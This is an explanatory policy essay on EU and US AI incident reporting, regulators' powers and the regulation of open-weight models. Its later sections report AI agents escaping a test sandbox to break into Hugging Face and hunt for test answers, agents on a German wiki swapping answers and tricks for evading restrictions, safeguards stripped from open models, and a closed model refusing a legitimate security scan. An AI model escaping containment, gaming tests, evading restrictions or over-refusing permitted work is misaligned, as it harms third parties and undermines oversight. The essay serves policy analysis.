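Suppose a hospital's chatbot drafts a discharge letter with ten times the right dose, and the patient dies. A regulator will learn of it only if somebody connects the death with the chatbot, recognises that the law requires a report and sends one. The regulator must then find out what went wrong and choose a remedy, from a letter of questions to a ban on the model.

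### What counts as a serious incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes them in a commentary:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
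- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that companies have complained about this. The word "indirectly" matters for chatbots because most of the harm they cause comes from what people do with their answers. In the example, a nurse measured out the dose, but the death still counts as a serious incident if the letter led to it. If a pharmacist had caught the error, it would not have counted, because the definition requires actual harm.

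Two reporting duties could apply to the death. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this as an early warning system that helps authorities notice harmful patterns. But the EU has postponed this duty, and drafting discharge letters is not a listed high-risk use.

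Article 55 already requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Commission has published a template for these reports and made clear that sending one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

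### How fast the report has to arrive

"Without undue delay" does not give a number of days, so the EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for the companies that have signed it. The deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
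| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority able to respond to the danger |
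| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |

Providers report a security breach sooner than a death because a breach may still be spreading while they investigate, whereas it can take a week just to establish that a chatbot's letter contributed to a death. After the first report, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

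New York's deadline applies to very few events. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, and one of those three requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

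The patient's death would almost certainly not qualify under the American laws, because nobody lost control of the model and the model did not deceive its developer. Those laws cover catastrophes and their warning signs, while the European definition also covers ordinary product failures that kill one person. Arnold and Llerena note that even when a company must report, the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

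### What the EU can do with a report

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had four main powers over providers of general-purpose models, which Gao lists by article.

The European Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. Its small evaluation staff limits how often it can do this.

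Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. Before making a demand, it may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

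Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Providers can also be liable for refusing corrective measures or supplying incomplete information (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes proposed rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. The restarts would suit an office with few staff and complicated cases, but a company could wait most of a decade to learn whether it would be fined.

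Because the Act sets no pass mark, the wrong dose alone would not prove that the developer had broken the law. The Commission would have to show, for instance, that the developer had failed to assess a systemic risk, or had known of the death and not reported it. A developer that had followed every procedure might therefore face no penalty under these rules, even if a fault in its model had caused a death.

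### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that each request was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

The Commission asked leading developers how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the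 company for not answering.

By mid-October the AI Office had reportedly decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, and had sent both companies requests about break-ins by their agents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the questions covered whether the companies ran models in environments the models could not escape. In November the Commission also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

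Three months after the first requests, the Commission was still gathering information. An open letter that Uuk summarises urged EU leaders to also use the later powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. It warned that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies do not have to disclose some of their most important judgements as decisions, such as when to stop testing. Officials may therefore receive a full set of results without learning why the company thought them sufficient.

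The AI Office has also opened three channels for information from outsiders. Any person or organisation can complain about a suspected breach that falls under the office's authority. Firms that build on a model can complain if its provider has not met its duties on documentation, copyright or security. People who work with a provider can use a confidential whistleblower tool.

In the hospital example, the patient's family could use the public channel, although they might not know that a chatbot drafted the letter. The software firm could complain that the developer's documentation left out a known weakness with doses. An employee of the developer could reveal that the company had discussed the weakness and decided not to mention it. The employee's evidence would probably help the most, because it would show what the developer knew.

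### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. The models had been taking a hacking test that was supposed to run in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off, and they had searched for the answers to the test.

OpenAI learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* recounts that Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events but could not tell which model was attacking it. Hugging Face's chief executive suspected a leading AI company because the attack was so sophisticated, but OpenAI had to confirm the source.

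Brando Benifei, a lawmaker who helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, Gao reports. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI did notify the office, so the formal channel partly worked. But the reporting period could not start until OpenAI knew its models were involved. If OpenAI learned this on 16 July, the five days the Code allows for reporting a security breach would have ended on 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public.

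It is less clear that the law required a report. Article 55 applies to models on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, replied that this did not give companies legal certainty.

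*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One reason to think this incident was reportable is that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to a family OpenAI had begun supplying to customers in June. If a similar attack involved only unreleased models, the Commission would have to rely on its broader reading of the law.

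California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for compulsory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more cautious view in July. They thought the models had arguably deceived OpenAI, and the test was not designed to make them attack a real company, but it was hard to show that an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage had materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need a full investigation to decide whether it must report, even though reports are meant to give officials the facts they need to investigate.

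Another reporting duty came from data protection law rather than AI law. HSF Kramer explains that the European and British rules apply to a breach of personal data even if no human attacker was involved. But the report would come from the organisation that held the data, so a data protection authority could learn that somebody's details had leaked without learning why an AI company's test had gone wrong.

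### Incidents that companies keep to themselves

Other cases suggest that the public hears about only some of these events. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and left about 18,000 messages on it. According to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), they were swapping answers to test questions and tricks for getting around their restrictions. The Next Web says Reuters established that OpenAI's leaders knew weeks before the company said anything. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after a Reuters report.

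A Commission spokesman confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent a report about the wiki, but would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, said that the company had not reported it. The spokesman's confirmation is the better evidence of whether a report existed by 7 September, but it does not show that OpenAI sent it on time.

The same article also reports a claim by outside researchers that OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The Commission had received no formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That reading is defensible, because nobody has shown that either the wiki or the RubyGems case caused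 one of the harms in the definition.

A company has good commercial reasons to interpret its duty to report incidents narrowly. A report may lead to questions, bad publicity and lawsuits, while keeping an incident secret avoids all three. The threat of a fine changes this only if the company expects somebody else to find out. So far, others often have found out, including victims, independent researchers and Britain's AI Security Institute.

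GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of the most serious cases and testing some legal protection for companies that report early and openly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, also covers near misses and how voluntary reporting can supplement mandatory reporting.

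A duty to report every near miss would be unworkable, though. In the earlier monitoring example, two checks caught 8,100 harmful outputs a day at one provider, and each could count as a near miss. Arnold and Llerena suggest reporting events that reveal something unexpected, such as a new dangerous ability or a failed safeguard, and letting companies combine less urgent cases in periodic reports. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the wiki incident because its agents had evaded their restrictions, whether or not anyone was hurt.

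### Harm that nobody connects with a model

The patient's death is harder to trace than a break-in. The hospital's records may show only that a doctor signed a letter with the wrong dose. If nobody noted that a chatbot drafted it, investigators will probably attribute the death to human error. Hugging Face at least knew that something had attacked it, and it has far more technical expertise than most hospitals.

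Even if the hospital suspects the chatbot, it has only the final letter. The software firm may have a record of the draft, and the model's developer may have the original request and answer. Any of the three could reasonably conclude that the fault lay elsewhere. The developer's reporting deadline starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a hospital that never contacts the developer can delay the report indefinitely. If the hospital had paid for a guarantee that the developer would store nothing, the original answer may no longer exist.

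A simple remedy would be to attach to every draft an identifier that records the model version and the time. The hospital could send the identifier to the software firm, which could pass it to the developer without the patient's name. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions. With a hospital chatbot, a patient's death would not appear in the developer's log, so the software firm and the hospital would need matching duties.

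A lawsuit can also bring the evidence together. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among several companies. The EU's revised product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, should fill part of the gap because they cover software and allow courts to order disclosure.

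### Taking a model off the market

The strongest remedy is to withdraw the model. The United States showed how quickly a government can do this when its export controls kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market from 12 June to 1 July.

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, usually for reasons of national security. The department does not have to show that a product has injured anyone or failed a published test, so it can act before any harm occurs. This could be vital if a model could help someone attack a power grid. But the company, like one that fails a secret test, may not know what to correct. The EU's procedure gives the provider more chance to respond, but the model may stay on sale for weeks or months in the meantime.

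The withdrawal lasted 19 days, which made things difficult for anyone who had built a product on the model. A software firm that took 20 working days to test its chatbot with a substitute would have finished on about 10 July, after the original had returned. In the meantime, it could have suspended the chatbot or switched to another model without proper testing. Switching without proper testing might have created new dangers, because a different model makes different mistakes.

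Suppose thousands of products use one model and together draft 100,000 hospital discharge letters a day. The model gets a dose wrong in one letter in 10,000, or ten a day. A regulator withdraws the model, and the products switch to an older one that gets a dose wrong in one letter in 2,000. The withdrawal has made patients less safe, because there are now 50 wrong doses a day. The case for withdrawal would be much stronger if the fault were that the model could help people build biological weapons.

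A regulator's threat to order a model off the market is also less believable when many organizations depend on it. A provider whose model runs in thousands of hospitals and banks knows that officials will hesitate to withdraw it, and so has less reason to fear an order than a small competitor does.

A regulator can reduce this problem by tailoring its order to the fault. It could require the provider to block questions about doses, disable the model's internet access, or limit a dangerous ability to customers whose identity the provider has checked. The maker of an infusion pump with a known defect can warn hospitals and let them use the pump with extra care until a replacement arrives. Similarly, a model's provider could warn every software firm that uses the model, then withdraw it on a fixed date.

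The law could also require large providers to keep available an earlier version that has passed its full assessment, and require hospitals and other essential services to test a substitute in advance. Both precautions cost money, and an earlier version helps only if it lacks the same fault. A substitute from a different developer is less likely to have that fault, but the software firm would have to retest the substitute whenever its developer changed it.

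## Open-weight models and the objections of open-source advocates

A regulator can order a provider to block questions about doses or to withdraw a model, but the order works only while the provider controls the model. A provider that publishes the weights gives up that control permanently. Open-source developers have argued since 2023 that rules designed for companies such as OpenAI would also stop research projects that sell nothing.

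### What the provider gives up

Suppose the software firm behind the hospital's chatbot downloads an open-weight model and runs it on the hospital's own computers. The doctors' requests and the model's answers stay on those computers, so the model's developer cannot check them with a classifier, count the wrong doses or ban a user.

If the developer later finds that the model gets children's doses wrong, it can publish a corrected version, but the hospital will keep the old one until somebody there replaces it. Unlike a pump maker, which knows which hospitals bought its pumps, the developer of a model with 50,000 downloads could do little more than post a warning, even if the Commission ordered a recall. In a report on American companies' use of Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) adds that people can rename a downloaded model, adapt it and pass it on inside other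 products. This makes all the copies far harder to find than a piece of telecoms equipment.

The provider's safeguards are also easy to remove. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, and people who have the weights can often reverse the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The House committee estimates that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a recent model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), takes a few thousand dollars of computing. Users can sometimes get past a refusal without removing the safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got an answer by repeating the request a few times.

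A test of refusals shows very little about an open-weight model. Even if the model got a perfect score on the refusal questions in the Chinese standard, somebody could, a few days later, post a version that refuses nothing.

Other parts of the product-safety scheme work better with open weights. The hospital's copy changes only when the hospital or its software firm changes it, so their test results stay valid longer. No government can cut off access to the copy overnight, as happened to users of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and patients' records stay in the building. AISI lists private hosting and a stable base that the provider cannot alter or discontinue among the benefits of open weights.

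The safety of an open-weight model depends almost entirely on the tests before release. If a company misses a dangerous ability in a closed model, it can still find it through monitoring and add a safeguard. In an open model, the ability remains available to anyone who has the weights, and people will later have better tools and more computing power for drawing it out. A provider that intends to publish the weights therefore needs a much wider safety margin than one that does not.

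### Duties for hosts, deployers and modifiers

Some duties that the developer can no longer carry out could pass to others. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, even if the download is free. The provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the site that hosts it. The developer can avoid becoming the provider by clearly ruling out use in the EU. If a firm still builds the model into a product and sells it there, that firm takes on a provider's duties, even though it did not train the model.

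Hosting sites could not realistically test everything they store. Hugging Face already held more than 250,000 models in 2023, and testing each for one hour would have taken about 140 people a year. Hosting sites could record who uploaded a model, remove it when a regulator orders them to, and warn the accounts that downloaded it. A digital fingerprint of the file would help them find exact copies, but not copies in which even one weight had been changed.

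A host could also check people's identities before they download the most dangerous models. The Commission considers such checks compatible with an open-source licence, provided they do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But anyone who passes the check can post a copy elsewhere.

Cloud companies that run open-weight models for paying customers can monitor outputs because the requests pass through their computers. They could use the same classifiers and logs as the provider of a closed model. This would cover a good deal of ordinary use, since the largest open models do not fit on an office computer. GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion parameters and would take up 320 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. A determined criminal could still rent servers and install the model on them, so a monitoring duty for cloud companies would mostly catch careless or unskilled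 users.

An organisation that runs the model itself has to take over the provider's work. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and adversarial testing among that organisation's tasks. A large hospital might manage this, but a village clinic could not. It would make more sense to put most of the duty on the software firm that sells the finished chatbot, and leave the hospital to keep logs and report errors.

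People who modify models are harder to regulate. The Commission's one-third compute rule doesn't cover most people who only remove safeguards. A law could instead base requirements on what the modification does. Anyone who publishes a version without refusals would have to label it, and anyone who trains a model further in hacking or virology would have to repeat the tests for dangerous abilities. Companies and universities would probably comply, but an anonymous uploader would have little reason to, so hosts would need to remove unlabelled versions when somebody reports them.

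### The case for leaving open projects alone

The advocates set out their case most fully in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a 2023 paper from the research group EleutherAI. GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, Open Future and LAION, a non-profit that publishes datasets and models, also signed it. The signatories were responding mainly to the European Parliament's draft duties for foundation models.

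Their most practical objection was that volunteers could not do the compliance work. The Parliament's draft required a quality management system, which normally means a defined final product and staff who know the law. The draft could also have required developers to hire outside auditors. Developers would have had to record how much energy training used, which open projects often cannot measure because they train on somebody else's computers. They would also have had to keep documents for ten years. EleutherAI had worked for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, so for most of its existence no organisation could have kept them.

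The signatories also argued that publishing a model is different from selling a product. Open-source contributors disclaim liability for their software, and a manufacturer that builds it into a product is responsible for the result. The drafts of two other EU laws, on cybersecurity and product liability, exempted open-source software supplied outside a commercial transaction, and the signatories wanted the AI Act to do the same. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the Act might otherwise treat upstream projects as commercial products.

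By this reasoning, an engineer who publishes a valve design should not have to certify every infusion pump that contains the valve. The comparison was reasonable for many open models in 2023. EleutherAI and its co-signatories described their own models as research artefacts that needed specific adaptation before use. The comparison fits recent models less well, because someone can download GLM-5.2 and use it for hacking without first building a product. A critic in Morrison (2023), *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source?*, similarly said that open source offers no easy way to take responsibility for misuse. Duties on downstream firms protect patients from a badly made chatbot, but no such firm is involved when a criminal downloads the model.

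The paper's best evidence that openness allows outside scrutiny is the case of Lensa, an app that turned users' photographs into glamorous portraits and tended to sexualise women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model trained on a public LAION dataset. A reporter searched the dataset and found specific images that encouraged this behaviour. Nobody outside the model's developer could have done this with a closed model. EleutherAI also released 16 language models, with 154 saved stages of training for each, so that researchers could study how a model memorises text or acquires a bias.

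Much of this scrutiny depended on open training data, but many providers publish only the weights. Researchers can still examine such a model's internal calculations and repeat the tests run on it, which is more than most closed models allow, but they cannot search the training data for the source of a fault. A developer that also publishes its data has a much stronger case for lighter regulation.

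The signatories' other main argument was that open models help small companies compete, because adapting one costs a fraction as much as training a large model. In the BigScience project, more than 1,200 researchers used a French public supercomputer to train a multilingual model, and other European groups have released models in languages that commercial developers largely neglected, such as Basque. Open models can also be cheaper to run. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the EU market, reports that one company cut the cost of running its AI by about 95% when it moved from Claude to DeepSeek.

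None of the signatories asked for a complete exemption for open models. They accepted basic duties on transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment for every foundation model on the market or in service, but wanted heavier duties to apply only to models that were commercially deployed or passed a threshold. Staff from Mozilla and Hugging Face had also helped write the AI Now brief that called for regulating developers, so the open-source movement and the supporters of regulation overlapped.

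### Risk compared with what is already available

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed that regulators ask about an open model's *marginal risk*, which is the danger it adds beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing technology. For example, withholding a model's weights prevents very little harm if the information people would get from it is in every chemistry textbook.

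*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the framework's six steps. Applied to the fear that an open model will help criminals break into hospitals, they are:

1. Specify the threat: who would attack, how, and what the model would do for them.
2. Estimate how often such attacks would happen without open models.
3. Examine the defences hospitals already have.
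4. Look for evidence that publishing the weights would make attacks more frequent or more damaging.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the additional attacks.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available in 2024 could not establish the marginal risk of open-weight models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They thought people disagreed partly because each study had covered only some of the steps in assessing that risk. Their finding counted against sweeping restrictions at the time, but it was weak support for publishing every model, since a lack of evidence about a danger doesn't show that the danger is small.

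The fifth step can favour openness, because defenders use the same models as attackers. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the training company DeepLearning.AI, reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for its defence because closed models would not help. The letter also says that Claude Fable 5 flagged a request from its author's team for a security scan of the team's own software. The probes and classifiers that make closed models safer do wrongly block harmless security work, which is a real drawback. A provider could reduce the problem by giving verified defenders fuller access, but a small firm in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply.

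Another letter from the same publisher, *When guardrails go wrong*, accuses the providers of closed models of lobbying against cheaper rivals. There is some support for this. Lawfare repeated a claim from one anonymous source, whom Axios described as close to the Trump administration, that every three to five months leading AI companies or their allies ask the administration to ban open-weight models. Closed-model companies have an obvious commercial motive, which is a reason to look for independent tests of their claims about open models. There are several such tests for 2026.

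### The EU's exemption

The AI Act gives providers of open-source models a limited exemption. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or documentation for firms that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not need an authorised representative in the EU. They still need a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission says these two duties remain because an open licence does not necessarily reveal what the developer trained the model on.

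To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain the model, use it, change it and pass it on, so a research-only licence does not qualify. The licence can require users to credit the developer or to share their own versions on the same terms. It can also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups.

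The provider must not charge for the model either, and the Commission interprets this broadly. A provider loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website with advertisements, if users have to buy support to run the model, or if it collects their personal data for anything except security. It may sell optional services as long as people can use the model without them.

Under these conditions, a licence that requires a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users does not count as open source. The House committee found that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separately. A provider that did this in Europe would have to produce the full documentation, which is a minor expense for a company of that size.

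The exemption exists because a published model is already fairly transparent, so some of the paperwork adds little. It ends when a model enters the systemic-risk class, because publishing the weights does not test the model for dangerous abilities and makes any such abilities permanent. The 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, with 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, would therefore need a full evaluation even if its developer gave it away.

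Some of the remaining duties fit such a model badly. Its provider must protect the weights from theft, which is pointless once they are public. The provider must also track serious incidents, but it cannot monitor copies that others run, so it can report only what users, journalists or victims tell it.

The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations also protects most volunteers, since few could afford that much computing. Huxiu tells Chinese companies that systemic-risk duties apply to any leading model with at least 70 billion parameters, but the Act contains no such rule. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the threshold.

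### How the providers have responded

Providers of open-weight models have split over the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its models, signed it, while Meta refused, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported in July 2025. The Commission suggests that providers that don't sign compare their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

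Chinese model developers stayed out of a different code, on labelling AI-generated content. By August 2026 about 190 organisations had signed it, including Meta, but Huxiu found mention of only one Chinese-owned signatory, the computer maker Lenovo. According to its commentary, developers that commit to the European market may run into Chinese restrictions on sending advanced models abroad, while those that hold back will face higher compliance costs in Europe. Their absence from a labelling code is weak evidence of whether they will test their models as the Act requires.

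Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to be good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and in August it announced that it would withhold the weights for two weeks of safety work (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, selected security partners examined the model during those two weeks, and Z.ai then released it under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive licences.

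So a Chinese company assessed its model before release without being legally required to, but it also set its own standard for passing. A month later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in this result. But even perfect refusals would not have lasted long after the weights were public, so the delay was probably more useful for giving the security partners a short head start in repairing software.

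### Testing the worst version of a model

If anyone can retrain an open model, its provider should test how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. OpenAI did this before releasing the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible.

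OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training equipment and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a model like OpenAI's from scratch. They first trained the company's open-weight model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its scores on general tests. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, using puzzles from security competitions. OpenAI did not publish the altered models.

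The researchers compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model whose refusals they had also removed. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help with making known biological threats. The retrained open model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. It did better than human experts on some written questions but worse at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model. It was worse than o3 at hacking.

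OpenAI used these results to answer two questions in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the High level. The company's safety group concluded that even OpenAI's best training methods had not done so. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, another open model already scored about as well.

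Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models in the same way as gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what those models could do at worst. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so it does not undermine the decision to release it. A more serious weakness is that the study used tests of biological knowledge and problem-solving as a proxy for the real danger, and did not test whether novices could do more in a laboratory with the model's help. OpenAI also built the model, chose the tests and judged the result.

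Even so, this is a much better test for open weights than counting refusals, and a law could require it for any high-risk model whose provider wants to publish the weights. Most volunteer projects could not pay for an attack on this scale, but few of them train models that would need one, and a public institute could run the test for those that do.

A provider can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially on hazardous biology, out of the training data and used only about half of several biology datasets. To test whether this worked, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets, after removing o4-mini's refusals in the same way. The open model was no worse at biology than its general ability would suggest.

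The finding is discouraging, but the filtering was mild. A model trained on half of a large body of biology text may learn nearly as much as one trained on all of it, and the two models probably differed in other ways too. The researchers also saw a possible benefit, since an attacker who trained the model on the missing biology might gain little. Stricter filtering could help with narrow subjects such as the handling of particular pathogens. It is less promising for hacking, because a model that can find and repair security flaws has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

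### When the baseline keeps rising

The gpt-oss results are for models from August 2025, and open models have improved a great deal since then. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older, although AISI considers that evidence weaker. Through most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models was 6 to 10 months.

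CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) independently found the same four-month gap in hacking ability, and rated the model's overall ability as level with that of a closed model from the previous December. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, then scored higher than GLM-5.2 on a NIST hacking test.

GLM-5.3 came even closer. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders five months earlier. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. But GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models on more complicated attacks. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests,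 researchers say*, 2026).

How much risk GLM-5.3 added depends on which model it is compared with. It was an incremental step from Kimi K3, which was already available, but it also gave everyone an ability that a company had withheld from the public in Mythos Preview. OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with models that were already available, while Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with the withheld model. The fairest baseline for deciding whether to publish weights is what an attacker can actually obtain, which includes other open models and whatever people can get out of closed ones despite the safeguards.

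That baseline is also flawed, because every release raises it. If each new open model is only 5% more dangerous than the last, no single release looks important, but ten of them together raise the danger by 63%. A regulator that asked only about marginal risk could approve all ten. OpenAI's first question guards against this, because it compares the model with a fixed level of danger. A high-risk class would need a similar fixed limit for open weights as well as a test of marginal risk.

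There is little public evidence yet of harm on the scale that the test scores suggest. Blanco reports that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had found no serious attacks publicly attributed to it, and that Lambert considers this a weakness in the case for banning open models. This is a fair point against the most urgent warnings, but a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model was involved in an attack, as Hugging Face discovered in July.

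The House committee describes a case that suggests the opposite. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek also sells access to its models as a service, so the attack doesn't show that the attacker needed the published weights.

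The committee also worries more broadly about dependence on China. It compares the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor used Chinese models for work such as customer assistance and programming. The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing, because a company can run a downloaded model without any connection to its developer, who cannot alter that copy or turn it off. But the model may still contain faults or hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss, as the committee warns, and replacing it could take months.

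The committee's "Know What Is Running" recommendation would be useful whatever country a model came from. If companies kept a list of the models inside their products, including the original model behind each adapted version, a regulator that found a fault would know whom to warn. The hospital's software firm could then learn that its renamed model was a version of the one with the wrong doses.

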